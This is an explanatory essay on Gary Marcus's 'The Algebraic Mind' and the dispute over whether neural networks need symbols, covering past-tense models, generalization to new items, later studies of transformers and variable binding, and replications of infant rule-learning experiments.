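# Gary Marcus's "The Algebraic Mind" and the dispute over whether neural networks need symbols

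## What the book claimed and whom it opposed

*The Algebraic Mind* (2001), by the cognitive psychologist Gary Marcus, addresses a long dispute in cognitive science over how human thought works. One side holds that the mind manipulates symbols, applying rules to symbols and variables as in algebra or a computer program. The other side, connectionism, explains cognition through networks of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Many connectionists hoped that such networks would make mental rules unnecessary. Marcus, then at New York University, argued that the most popular networks of the time could not do this because they lacked variables, structured representations and records of individuals. He did not reject neural networks altogether, and expected that adequate ones would turn out to implement symbol manipulation.

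### How the networks work

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their collaborators published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes of network models of the mind. Connectionism grew quickly after that. Marcus was an early enthusiast and built such models as a student. He then went to MIT to work with the psychologist Steven Pinker, drawn by Pinker's lecture on the English past tense.

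Most of the models in dispute are what Marcus calls multilayer perceptrons, which he explains in chapter 2. Such a network has a layer of input units, one or more layers of hidden units and a layer of output units. Each unit holds a number, its activation. The modeller decides what the input and output units stand for, such as the word *cat* or the feature "furry". Each hidden or output unit multiplies each activation it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a function, such as a threshold.

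Hidden units matter because networks without them cannot do some simple tasks. One such task is computing exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that no set of weights running directly from the inputs to the output can compute it. A network with two hidden units can, if each unit switches on only when its total input reaches 1. The first hidden unit receives both inputs with weights of 0.5, so it switches on only when both are on. The second receives them with weights of 1, so it switches on when at least one is on. The output unit receives the second hidden unit with a weight of 1 and the first with a weight of -1, so it switches on only when exactly one input is on.

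Nobody has to set these weights by hand. Training starts from random weights and a list of examples, each of which pairs an input with a target output. Back-propagation, the usual learning method, then adjusts each weight in proportion to its share of the error. For a connection from hidden unit h to output unit o, the change is

Δw = η · δₒ · aₕ, where δₒ = (tₒ − aₒ) · aₒ · (1 − aₒ)

Here a is an activation, t the target and η the learning rate, a small constant. A hidden unit has no target of its own, so the method gives it a blame score:

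δₕ = aₕ · (1 − aₕ) · Σ δₒwₕₒ

The sum runs over the output units that h feeds, and the weights from the inputs to h change by η · δₕ · aᵢ. Over many passes the error shrinks, though it can settle at a value that is lowest only among nearby weight settings. Jeffrey Elman's simple recurrent network also feeds the hidden units a copy of their own previous state at each step. It can process a sentence one word at a time and learn to predict the next word. Marcus counts it as a multilayer perceptron.

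### A past tense without rules

English has about 180 irregular verbs, such as *sing–sang*. The rest take *-ed*, and young children at some point begin to say *breaked* and *goed*, which they probably did not pick up from adults. Such errors had long seemed to show that children learn a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 model produced similar errors with 460 input units, 460 output units and no hidden layer. Each unit stood for a sequence of three phonetic features. After training on pairs of stems and past tenses, the same network handled both regular and irregular verbs and inflected some verbs that were new to it. No unit corresponded to a rule, and Rumelhart and McClelland presented the model as a "distinct alternative" to the view that children learn one. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) rank the chapter describing the model among the most heavily criticized documents in cognitive science,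 and credit it with prompting much research.

The most influential critique came in 1988 from Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*. They praised the model for being explicit enough to test, but found that it could not represent certain words. One Australian language has *algal* ("straight") and *algalgal* ("ramrod straight"). The model represented each word as a set of overlapping three-sound sequences, and because these two words have the same set, it could not tell them apart.

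Pinker and Prince also distinguished three views of what a successful network would mean for symbolic theories. In implementational connectionism, networks supply the elementary operations from which the brain builds its rules, as circuits do for a computer program, and the symbolic theory remains true at its own level. Eliminative connectionism holds that networks replace the symbolic theory, so "add *-ed*" is only a handy summary whose parts correspond to nothing in the brain. On an intermediate view, theorists would have to revise their symbols in light of the networks but would not give them up. Pinker and Prince placed Rumelhart and McClelland with the eliminativists. In a message they circulated that September, Prince and Pinker (1988) granted that pattern-associating networks may well explain irregular verbs, but said that the regular past tense is a different kind of phenomenon.

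In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Marcus argued that eliminative models cannot extend universal rules beyond the range of their training examples. In chapter 1 of the book, he drops the terms "eliminative" and "implementational". He objects that people tend to put "mere" in front of "implementational", although finding out how neurons carry out symbol manipulation would be an enormous advance. He adds that few researchers call themselves eliminative connectionists, so there is no clear statement of the position to argue with. He therefore targets a class of models and leaves open whether a given multilayer perceptron replaces a rule or implements one. He thinks some implement a rule without their makers noticing.

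Audiences kept mistaking Marcus for an opponent of all neural networks, but in the preface he insists that he is "not an anti-connectionist." He thought the popular models were a small part of what was possible, and he wanted people to explore the rest. He also says that he cannot prove that the mind manipulates symbols. At most, he can show that the idea fits the facts and that the alternatives proposed so far do not. His argument did not cover alternatives that nobody had yet proposed, so his verdict on the networks of 2001 does not automatically apply to later ones.

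### Three hypotheses

Symbol manipulation, as Marcus reconstructs it in chapter 1, consists of three hypotheses:

- The mind represents abstract relations between variables.
- The mind has recursively structured representations, in which a finished combination can become a part of a larger one.
- The mind keeps its representations of individuals distinct from its representations of kinds.

Each is independent of the others, so a network may satisfy one and fail the rest. This was another reason to drop the choice between "eliminative" and "implementational".

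Marcus thought that whether a system contains "symbols" depends on how the word is defined. By his own permissive standard, a network with a unit for *cat* has a symbol for cats. Spreading a concept over many units doesn't set networks apart, since a computer also spreads the letter A over eight bits. The competing accounts differ over what a system can do with its representations. For instance, the rule "add *-ed* to the verb stem" contains a variable, the placeholder "verb stem", and the relation holds whatever fills it. The main technical question of chapter 3 is whether standard networks can learn such relations.

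### The book on the table and the table on the book

Chapter 4 deals with structure. Anyone who can think of the book on the table can also think of the table on the book, which has the same parts in a different arrangement, and of the butterfly on the book on the table. A network that represents a scene by switching on its features loses the arrangement, because it switches on "box", "pot" and "inside" both for a box inside a pot and for a pot inside a box. Adding a unit for every possible arrangement would avoid this, but the number of units would grow exponentially with the length of the description.

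Elman had suggested that a simple recurrent network could manage with a loose approximation to recursion, in which each sentence leaves its own pattern of activity in the hidden units. Marcus replied with one of Elman's graphs, where *John burns house*, *Mary burns house* and *lion burns house* all end at practically the same point because each is followed by the end of the sentence. The network retains information that helps it predict the next word, and knowing who burned the house does not help it do that. Marcus acknowledges that the graph shows only two dimensions of the hidden activity. The other dimensions may preserve the difference, but training does not guarantee this.

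Storing many facts in one set of weights also causes problems, because training a network on a new fact can make it produce false ones. Rumelhart and Todd trained a network on facts about plants and animals. When it was given the fact that an emu is a bird, it correctly predicted that an emu has feathers and wings. But when they taught it that a penguin is a bird that cannot fly, its output also classified the penguin as a fish, with gills and scales. Marcus trained a network on 16 people and then on one new fact, that Aunt Esther had won the lottery. The network then wrongly predicted that 11 of the other 15 people had won too. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly had fixed the penguin error by mixing the new facts with the old ones during training. This meant repeating all 56 old facts every time the new one was presented, and Marcus did not believe that people learn like that.

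His own proposal builds on registers, which he describes in chapter 3, *Relations between Variables*. A register is a memory device with two or more stable states that keeps its value until something overwrites it. A single unit that feeds back into itself can act as a register. With the right weight, an input of 1 sets it to 1, an input of 0 sets it to 0, and an input of 0.5 leaves it unchanged. Registers might also exist inside cells, for example in changes of gene expression. People have some memory that can be updated after a single exposure. For example, a driver who usually parks in lot L but parked in lot E today can walk to the right lot in the evening.

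Marcus supposes that the mind has a large stock of empty treelets, which are ready-made trees of register sets. To store "box inside pot", the mind writes the codes for "box", "inside" and "pot" in the subject, relation and object positions of a treelet. To store "pot inside box", it puts the code for "pot" in the subject position and the code for "box" in the object position. Each concept has the same code in every treelet. Because each fact has its own treelet, Aunt Esther's winnings are not attributed to anyone else, and damage to one treelet destroys only one fact.

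Treelets also need fewer units than Paul Smolensky's tensor products, a rival scheme that binds a role to its filler by a kind of multiplication. If a filler takes ten units and a role three, a tensor product would need 24.3 million units for a tree with five levels, while the registers in a treelet increase only in proportion to the size of the structure. In another rival scheme, units for a role and its filler fire in the same rhythm, and the usual estimate is that fewer than ten such rhythms can stay distinct at once. That may be enough for short-term memory, but hardly for the facts a person learns over a lifetime. The drawback of treelets is that they only store information, so the automatic generalization that networks offer has to come from some other device.

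Most of this is conjecture, by Marcus's own account. He knew of no direct evidence on whether the brain's registers, if it has any, have two states or more. He left open whether treelets are fixed in size or can grow, and what machinery would fill and search them, though he guessed that it works something like a telephone exchange. He called it a "hunch" that the brain has a stock of basic instructions, such as "copy" and "compare", which apply to any value a register can hold. None of his reasons for preferring treelets to their rivals was decisive, he said. He was surer that the workable schemes all distinguish simple elements from complex ones, combine them, and let the results enter new combinations, which is what the symbolic account of recursion requires. His hypothesis about structure could therefore be right even if the brain does not use treelets.

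### Felix and cats in general

In chapter 5, Marcus argues that the mind keeps knowledge about kinds, such as cats, separate from knowledge about individuals, such as Felix, even where the two depend on each other. Someone who lives alone with a three-legged dog will see that dog nearly every time they see one at all, but they still believe that dogs have four legs because they count individual dogs rather than sightings.

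The input units of a standard network stand for properties or kinds. Two cats with the same properties activate the same units, so the network cannot distinguish Felix from his twin, or one cat from the pair. Stronger activation for two cats would not help if strength also indicates how clearly one cat is in view. Nor would labelling one unit "Felix", because some mechanism would still have to track Felix and recognize him when his appearance changes.

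An experiment by Cristina Sorrentino shows how children keep track of an individual object. She showed three-year-olds a toy bear in a bib and told them, "This is Zavy." She then moved the bear, took off its bib, put an identical bear in the old spot and put the bib on the second bear. When asked for Zavy, the children pointed to the first bear. Marcus gave the task to a multilayer perceptron, and its "Zavy" unit responded more strongly to the second. The network had associated the name with the properties presented alongside it. The children relied more on the bear's path through space than on its appearance.

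Infants seem to follow objects in the same way. Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues showed four-month-olds a rod passing behind one screen and then an identical rod coming out from behind another, with nothing crossing the gap between them. When the screens were lifted, the infants looked longer at one rod than at two, as if they had expected two. Yuko Munakata and colleagues had built a simple recurrent network that predicts that an object will come back into view once a screen has passed. But its input would be the same if someone had swapped the object for a duplicate behind the screen. The network cannot represent the difference between an object that persists and one that has been replaced, and no training on such input could teach it to.

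Marcus suspected that this distinction cannot be learned and must be innate, a question he takes up in chapter 6. His example does not establish this, because it concerns networks that receive only the visible features of a scene, and richer input might support more learning. He preferred models such as Tony Simon's, which creates a separate record with its own number tag for each object. But he thought simple records were too rigid, because a basic database has room only for the fields its designer foresaw.

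### Twenty-one models of the past tense

In chapter 3, Marcus supports the hypothesis about variables with two case studies, one on infants who listened to an artificial grammar and one on the past tense. For the past tense, he found 21 network models of inflection and compared them with the theory that he and Pinker defended, in which the speaker searches memory for an irregular form and, if that fails, adds *-ed* to the stem by rule. He judged the models against three facts about people.

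People add *-ed* to words unlike any they know. They might say, for example, that Yeltsin *outgorbacheved* Gorbachev. A default ending need not be frequent. Fewer than 10 percent of German nouns take the plural *-s*, but a German who has read two books by Thomas Mann would speak of reading two *Thomas Manns*, not *Thomas Männer*. People also attach the ending to the stem. Asked for the past tense of the invented verb *spling*, adults may offer *splang* or *splinged* but hardly ever the blend *splanged*.

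| Kind of model | Number | Adds *-ed* to unusual new words | Handles an infrequent default | Avoids blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path for all verbs | 14 | 2 yes (both doubtful), 6 no, 6 untested or unclear | 1 yes, 1 no, 12 untested | 1 yes, 13 no |
| Classifier | 4 | 1 yes, 3 untested or not applicable | 3 yes, 1 untested | 1 yes, 3 not applicable |
| Built-in path that copies the stem | 3 | 3 yes | 3 yes | 3 yes |

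The three models that passed every test were Westermann and Goebel's (1995), Westermann's (1999) and a hybrid by Hare, Elman and Daugherty (1995). Westermann and Goebel openly followed the rule-and-memory theory, while Hare, Elman and Daugherty meant their hybrid as an alternative to it. But in the hybrid, six fixed connections carry the stem unchanged to a "clean-up" network, which lets the stem and *-ed* through only when the guess at an irregular form is weak. Marcus considered this another version of the rule-and-memory theory. The hybrid's designers had credited its hidden layer for its success, but Marcus and Justin Halberda found that it handled new words just as well without that layer, and that it produced far more blends when they removed the clean-up network.

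Single-path networks also had hidden layers, and their encodings were better than those of the 1986 original. In *Implementations are not conceptualizations*, MacWhinney and Leinbach (1991) revised the verb-learning model to meet Pinker and Prince's criticisms, but their version is among the thirteen that failed on blends. A 1993 model by Plunkett and Marchman produced blends like *ated* in 6.8 percent of cases and forms like *eated* in under 1 percent, whereas preschool children produce about 4 percent *eated* and under 1 percent *ated*. On Marcus's analysis, the model produces blends because one set of connections changes the vowel, another adds the ending, and nothing prevents both from acting on the same verb. Classifiers avoid this problem by giving only the verb's class as output, but they then need a rule outside the network to copy the stem and add the ending.

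The comparison of the 21 models is strongest on blends, although one single-path model, by Nakisa, Plunkett and Hahn, avoided them. The evidence on infrequent defaults is limited, because nobody had tested 13 of the models on them. Westermann and Goebel's success rests on four new words. Their network got three right after training on a vocabulary that was 52 percent regular, which is a much easier case than German *-s*.

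Connectionists answered mainly by disputing the facts about how people use language. In 2002 McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, challenged Pinker's theory, including data that Marcus had helped to collect. They argued that a rule should appear suddenly and apply uniformly, but three children's use of the regular past tense rose unevenly over about a year. Use of *-ed* also depends on sound and meaning. Adults rate the regular past tense of an invented verb more highly when the verb resembles a reliably regular group, such as verbs that end like *rush* or *laugh*. They tend to inflect the invented verb *frink* as *frank* when the context suggests drinking, and more often as *frinked* when it suggests blinking.

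McClelland and Patterson cite Hahn and Nakisa's finding that German speakers use *-s* almost uniformly only with surnames. Two members of the Mann family are *Manns*, but two girls called Ulrike can be *Ulriken*. If this is right, Marcus's second test requires networks to reproduce a default that German does not have. The finding does not undermine his third test, because speakers whose choice between *splang* and *splinged* depends on sound and meaning still do not say *splanged*.

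## Why standard networks failed to extend a rule to new items

Marcus's main evidence that standard networks cannot learn relations between variables comes from a simple task. A network is trained on four strings of digits, 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, and has to return each one unchanged. It then receives 1111. People who see the same examples answer 1111, but a multilayer perceptron trained by back-propagation generally gives 1110.

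Both answers fit the examples. The last digit was 0 in all four, so they don't show that it can be 1, and *Relations between Variables* accepts the network's answer as mathematically sound. Marcus objects that people do not generalize this way. His evidence for this task is informal, since he just asked some adults.

Marcus calls "copy the input" a universally quantified one-to-one mapping, or UQOTOM. The rule covers every item in a class and gives each a different output. Family names often work this way, so the child of a Mr. Bfltspk is a Bfltspk. Marcus chose such rules because a new item always needs a new output, which a network cannot produce by remembering earlier outputs. By contrast, whether a number is odd has only two answers, so a network may get new numbers right by sorting them into a category it already has.

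Marcus defined a network's training space as all inputs made up only of feature values that appeared in training. In the example, the first three digits each took both values in training, but the fourth was always 0. So 1111 lies outside the training space, while 1100 lies inside it even though it was not one of the four training strings. Networks can often handle new items like 1100, but Marcus claimed that they cannot extend a one-to-one rule to items like 1111.

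Marcus limited the claim to tasks in which people generalize freely, which they don't always do. When Ghahramani, Wolpert and Jordan secretly altered the feedback people got while pointing at one or two places on a screen, people adjusted their aim at those places, but much less at places further away.

### Digits and blickets

In 1998 Marcus ran a larger version of the task on a network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units. The network learned to copy ten-digit binary strings when he trained it on all 1,024 of them. When he trained it only on the even numbers, which end in 0, it copied the first nine digits of an odd number but gave 0 for the last. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples, or the number of hidden units or layers made no difference.

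He also tested a simple recurrent network with 13 input units, 13 output units and 40 hidden units, in which each word had its own input and output unit. He trained it on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a". People complete the sentence with "blicket", but the network activated "rose" or "tulip" in some runs and no word strongly in others, depending on its random starting weights.

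To test whether the network failed only because "blicket" was completely new to it, Marcus also trained it on sentences like "the bee sniffs the blicket". This did not help. In a similar test, he taught the digit network to copy both even and odd numbers, and then to reverse strings, using only even numbers as examples. It did not reverse the odd ones correctly. An item can therefore be familiar and still lie outside the training space of a particular rule. People handle such cases easily. After seeing that W X H becomes H X W and that H K X becomes X K H, they turn S O C into C O S.

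### Why each output unit learns alone

The failure results from the back-propagation formula, which changes a weight by the product of the learning rate, the output unit's error signal (δₒ) and the activation of the sending unit. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the target 0, the output 0.6 and the sending activation 0.5. The error signal is (0 − 0.6) × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.144, and the weight changes by 0.1 × −0.144 × 0.5 = −0.0072. If the sending activation is 0, the weight does not change, however large the error.

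Marcus draws two consequences from this, which he calls training independence. First, an input unit that stays at 0 throughout training keeps its starting weights. In the even-number simulation, the last input unit is always off, so its connections stay random. Second, the formula for an output unit contains only that unit's own target and activation, so the tenth unit's training is unaffected even if the other nine learn to copy their digits. Its target is 0 in every example, so every example pushes it toward 0.

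The output units share a hidden layer, so an error at one can change hidden units that another depends on. *Relations between Variables* argues that this is not enough, because each output unit must still learn separately how to respond to the hidden units. Adding hidden units provides more combinations of features but does not change that last step. More examples of the same kind do not help either, so a network trained on "an X is an X" with 999 words would still fail on the thousandth.

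Marcus supported this reasoning mainly with simulations. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues proved a general version in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023), showing that fully connected networks fail on symbols that did not occur in training, however much data they are trained on. The proof relies on a symmetry, which is easiest to see when the task is to judge whether two symbols are the same. Suppose that C and D never occurred in training and that each position has its own input units. Swapping the units for C and D in the second position would not affect training, but it would turn the pair CC into CD. Training therefore can't teach the network to tell the two pairs apart, although the correct answer is "same" for CC and "different" for CD.

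These results concern what a multilayer perceptron learns from restricted examples. The network can represent the copying rule, since suitable weights from each input to the matching output will copy any string, and back-propagation can find such weights if the examples cover every unit.

The failure also disappears if a single unit represents the whole variable, with a number as its activation. Such a network has only one connection to learn, and a weight of 1 copies every number, so a few examples are enough. Marcus says that this network implements the rule, because the unit is the variable, its activation is the current value and the weight is the relation between variables. But the network is very limited. It cannot learn a telephone directory, for instance, and it is hard to see how it could add a suffix to a verb.

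One critic suggested sliding a one-unit network along the string so that it copies one digit at a time. Marcus replied that this was a symbolic program, "repeat for each digit: copy", in which the device that moves the network along performs most of the task.

### Elman's reply

In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, Elman (1998) answered that "outside the training space" has two meanings. It usually refers to any input that did not occur in training, such as a familiar noun in a new grammatical position. Marcus meant an input with a feature the network had never received. Elman thought failure on unfamiliar features was appropriate, because animals fail in the same way. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop neurons that respond to them, and people cannot see infrared light.

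The comparison fits the network that never received a final 1. It fits the "bee sniffs the blicket" and string-reversal simulations less well, because those networks had received the feature and still did not extend the rule to it.

Elman was more interested in familiar words in new positions, and showed that networks can handle them. He trained a simple recurrent network on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" was never a direct object. After 5,000 training steps the network did not predict "boy" after "the girl talks to", but after 10,000 it did. "Boy" had appeared in many of the same contexts as "girl" and "Bob", so the network had formed similar internal representations for all three words.

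In the book, Marcus replied that this is not a one-to-one mapping. Many nouns can follow "talks to", and the network only has to put "boy" in the right group. But "A blicket is a" has only one correct continuation, "blicket", which was never the correct answer during training.

Marcus had also found that such successes may not last. He trained a network on sentences in which John and Bill love Mary and Susan, and it predicted both women about equally after "John blickets". When he then trained it on "John blickets Susan" alone, its prediction of Mary fell, though no person would conclude that John cannot blicket Mary. Elman's network likewise stopped predicting "boy" as an object when training continued without examples of that use. Elman saw this as an advantage, because children must learn that some combinations they never hear are ungrammatical, such as "she disappeared the ice".

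Elman's broader answer was that modellers give each word its own unit only for convenience. In a distributed representation, a word is a pattern across many units that stand for features such as sounds. "Blicket" contains no new sounds, so it would lie inside the training space.

Marcus objected that some new items have new features under any realistic code. He also raised the "superposition catastrophe", which arises when a network has to give several answers at once. Suppose a network about a family represents Arthur by units 1 and 2, Victoria by 3 and 4, Penny by 1 and 3, and Mike by 2 and 4. If Penny's children are Arthur and Victoria, the correct output switches on all four units, but that is also the pattern for Penny and Mike. A network that predicts the next word has the same difficulty, because the combined features of all possible nouns would include features of verbs. Elman reported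 that hidden units still grouped words by category when he used distributed codes, but this does not show that the output units could separate the words.

Superposition does not explain the failure on "a blicket is a", which has only one answer. Hadley (2001) pointed out in *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns* that a network can complete this sentence if its training words contained all the features of "blicket". People have also heard all the sounds in "blicket", so they may be staying within their training space when they complete the sentence. Marcus could reply that if a network succeeds only because the modeller chose the right encoding, then the encoding explains the success, and the theory has to treat that encoding as innate.

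According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Atticus Geiger and colleagues showed in 2023 that ordinary networks can generalize same-different judgments if their inputs have distributed representations. This result refutes a broad claim that such networks cannot learn relations, but the judgments have only two possible outputs and do not require copying.

Hadley nevertheless agreed that training a network on the examples cannot explain what people do. After reading "Rose biffle biffle zarple zarple rose" and the same sentence with "frog", anyone can complete the version that begins with "blicket" in seconds. He argued that synapses cannot reorganize themselves usefully in that time, so people must be combining skills they already have. If so, Marcus's simulations retrain a network on a problem that people solve without retraining. Large language models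 are closer to Hadley's description, since they can continue a new pattern in a prompt while their weights stay fixed.

### Copying in transformers

These models are transformers, networks that read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and usually predict the next one. At each position the network holds a vector (a list of numbers) that at first encodes the token there. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It then compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, which gives a score for each. It converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1 and mixes the values in those proportions. If one position's proportion is close to 1, the head copies that position's value to the current one.

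An attention head uses the same matrices for every token, so if it has learned to copy the second word of "a rose is a" and "a tulip is a", it can also copy "blicket" from "a blicket is a". But the network must then turn the copied vector back into a word, and Marcus's problem can return at that step.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues studied both steps with symbols that were absent from training. They first considered tasks with fixed labels, such as +1 for two identical symbols and −1 for two different ones. For a very wide one-layer transformer in which only the final layer learns, they proved that the error on new symbols shrinks toward zero as the training examples grow in number and variety. They concluded that Marcus's 1998 criticism does not hold for transformers.

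Their results on copying, however, support him. A network that consists only of attention and trains on A → A, B → B and C → C makes almost no progress on D → D when its vectors have many dimensions, though the proof covers only early training. Training changes the network mainly along the directions of the vectors for A, B and C, and with that many dimensions the vector for D is nearly at right angles to all of them. Copying is the simplest of Marcus's one-to-one mappings, so his criticism still holds in the case he cared about most.

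Adding one trainable number to each head solves the problem. This in effect builds in a copy operation: along with its usual output, the head passes on a copy of the vectors it attends to, scaled by that number. The number scales every part of every vector equally, much as a single weight copies every value in Marcus's one-unit network.

*To See the Unseen* (2026) describes the same obstacle: training teaches a model not to produce tokens it has never seen, because such a token is a wrong answer in every example, like the final 1 in the even-number simulation. It also proposes a similar remedy, separate attention heads that only copy. Commercial language models mostly avoid the difficulty by splitting unfamiliar words into familiar pieces, which is close to what Elman recommended.

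### Variables inside trained networks

Other studies test whether transformers learn to use variables when all the tokens are familiar. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a model with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 short programs. A program might contain the lines k=2, j=k and w=j, mixed with irrelevant assignments, and the model had to give the value of w. At first the model guessed digits and was right about 12 percent of the time. It then reached 56 percent by favouring numbers from the first two lines. Finally it learned to follow the chain of assignments, and its accuracy on new programs rose above 99.9 percent.

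To find out how the model did this, Wu and colleagues replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from when it processed a program containing a different number or name. One set of dimensions carried numbers and another carried variable names. Swapping only these had the intended effect in 92 percent of cases for numbers and 87 percent for names. The model had learned to store a value and look it up by name, although nobody had built this in. But all 26 names and ten digits occurred in training, so the study does not test extension to new symbols.

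Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama3-70B, a language model with openly available weights. They gave it two examples of a pattern and the start of a third, such as "cat lamp cat, sky fork sky, pen moon", where the answer is "pen". With tokens picked at random from its vocabulary, the model was right 95 percent of the time. It appears to work in three steps:

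- Heads in early layers compare the tokens within each example and mark the last one as a repeat of the first (role A) or of the second (role B).
- Heads in middle layers use these marks to predict which role comes next.
- Heads in later layers fetch the token that fills this role in the unfinished example.

Yang and colleagues separated roles from words by using pairs of prompts in which the same token played role A in one and role B in the other. Copying the activity of the early or middle heads from one prompt to the other pushed the model toward the other rule's answer. Disabling the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero.

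Marcus expected a successful network to have this kind of mechanism, but the match is only approximate because the heads that represent roles also retain some information about the particular token. Yang and colleagues see the result as supporting the view that abstract reasoning needs symbol processing, but as evidence against the view that the mechanisms for such processing must be innate. They acknowledge that attention has useful features built in, since it compares items and separates the information used to select an item from the information it retrieves.

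High accuracy alone does not show how a model finds an item. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) distinguishes transformers that use the item's position, which is brittle, from those that match its content, and reports that training on images shifts models toward matching content.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested whether the built-in equipment matters. They trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of pattern, with one complete example per prompt. They then altered the internal activity that encoded the rule and measured how often the network switched to the answer the other rule would give. With 200 training prompts and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the networks almost never switched, and they also failed on new prompts. Marcus would have expected this, because 200 prompts with four different tokens each can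 include at most 800 of the 10,000 tokens. With 100,000 prompts, the networks always switched.

Removing special features of attention made little difference. Even a multilayer perceptron with no attention reached 100 percent accuracy in all five runs. In a harder test, each token had filled only role A or only role B during training, and the roles were then reversed. The perceptron failed with a vocabulary of 100 tokens but made no errors with 10,000.

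This is the most serious challenge to Marcus among these studies, because tokens had to appear in positions they had never occupied. But unlike the networks he criticized, this one learns a code of 64 numbers for each token and uses the same code at every position and to produce the output. What it learns about a token in one position therefore affects how it handles that token elsewhere. This cannot happen in a network with training independence. The test also did not require the network to produce a new token, since every token had been a correct answer during training.

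Li and Webb's intervention suggests that the multilayer perceptron keeps the role separate from the token, as Marcus's prediction requires, but they do not yet know how it represents the two roles. The perceptron's success counts against Marcus's stronger statement in 1998 that only a system with innate symbol-manipulating machinery could extend such rules, unless the shared code qualifies as such machinery. People seem to learn the rule from restricted data, and this result does not show that a network can. The perceptron needed nearly a million prompts, in about 40,000 training steps of 24 prompts each.

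## The infant experiments and the connectionist replies

The best-known evidence that people learn rules from far less data than Li and Webb's perceptron comes from infants who had listened to an artificial language for two minutes. Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues (1999) ran three experiments, each with 16 infants about seven months old, and published them in *Science* while the book was in press. The infants heard three-word "sentences". In the first experiment, half heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and the other half heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti". There were 16 different sentences, each played three times. The test sentences used only new words, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe".

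Infants cannot report what they have learned, so the experimenters measured how long each infant looked at a flashing light. A loudspeaker beside the light repeated one test sentence until the infant had looked away for two seconds or 15 seconds had passed. The parent and the observer wore headphones playing music so they could not hear the sentence and influence the result. Infants who had picked up the pattern should look longer when a sentence broke it. On average they looked for 9.0 seconds during inconsistent sentences and 6.3 seconds during consistent ones, and 15 of the 16 infants showed this difference.

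The second experiment removed a possible shortcut. In the first, a few of the ABA training sentences had syllables starting with a voiced consonant (such as *g*), an unvoiced one (such as *t*) and another voiced one, in that order, and the ABA test sentences had the same sequence. Infants could have learned this sequence of sounds instead of the rule. In the new version every training consonant was voiced, so training gave no information about how voiced and unvoiced consonants combine. Each test sentence mixed the two kinds, as in "ba po ba". Again 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the inconsistent sentences, on average for 7.35 seconds against 5.6 for the consistent ones.

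ABB also contains an immediate repetition and ABA does not, so infants might have listened only for repetitions. The third experiment compared ABB with AAB, which both contain an immediate repetition, and all 16 infants looked longer at the inconsistent pattern (8.5 seconds against 6.4). Infants could still have told these patterns apart by the last two words alone. But *Relations between Variables* mentions pilot data in which infants also distinguished AAB from BAB, where the last two words follow the same pattern.

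Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants have at least two ways of learning. One tracks statistics, such as how often one syllable follows another, and the other learns rules over variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". Tracking syllable statistics could not explain the results, because none of the test words had occurred in training. A simple recurrent network failed the task because of training independence, meaning that the connections for each unit are trained separately, so what the network learned about the training words did not carry over to new ones.

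### Replications

For more than twenty years nobody published a close replication, although textbooks presented the result as established. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, repeated the second experiment with the original recordings and 96 seven-month-olds in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked for almost the same time during inconsistent sentences (6.60 seconds) and consistent ones (6.52 seconds). Because of technical faults, one laboratory played the test sentences in a fixed order and another lost the last three trials for ten infants. The syllables also contained English sounds that may have been unfamiliar to Dutch infants. However, no laboratory found a difference close to the original.

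In September 2026, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues published a much larger study, *ManyBabies 3*. They tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories and analysed the data from 650, using newly recorded syllables that sound distinct in many languages. The estimated effect of consistency on looking time was almost exactly zero, with a margin of about 3 percent either way. In the original version of this experiment, infants had looked 31 percent longer during inconsistent sentences. Only one of the 31 samples, with 15 infants, showed a significant effect. Age, exposure to a second language and the method of measuring looking made no difference.

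Visser and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 30, meaning that the data are about 30 times more probable if there is no effect than if there is one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the factor depends on how large an effect one expects, and their model allowed effects of any size, which favours the conclusion that there is none. The narrow margin around zero is more convincing, but it doesn't settle what happens under the original conditions. Only 19 of the infants were seven-month-olds learning English and tested with the original method, and this small group showed no effect either.

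Earlier studies had given mixed results. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams (2018), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, pooled 63 experiments with 1,318 infants and concluded that infants learn such patterns best from stimuli that mean something to them, such as speech or pictures of animals. According to Visser and colleagues, the average effect in that analysis was 0.25 standard deviations, and about 0.4 for meaningful and speech-like stimuli. The three original experiments had effects of 1.13, 0.76 and 1.19. Geambașu and colleagues add that the analysis found signs of publication bias, which would make its averages too high.

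The positive results are also hard to combine into one account. Marcus and his collaborators (2007) found that infants learned the patterns from syllables but not from tones, instrument sounds or animal sounds, unless they had heard the rule in speech first. This fits poorly with the idea of a rule that applies to any item. Yet Ferguson, Franconeri and Waxman (2018) reported in *Very young infants learn abstract rules in the visual modality* that three-month-olds learned rules from visual sequences laid out in space. In some experiments infants looked longer at the familiar pattern than at the new one, and researchers counted this as learning too. Counting a difference in either direction makes successes by chance more likely.

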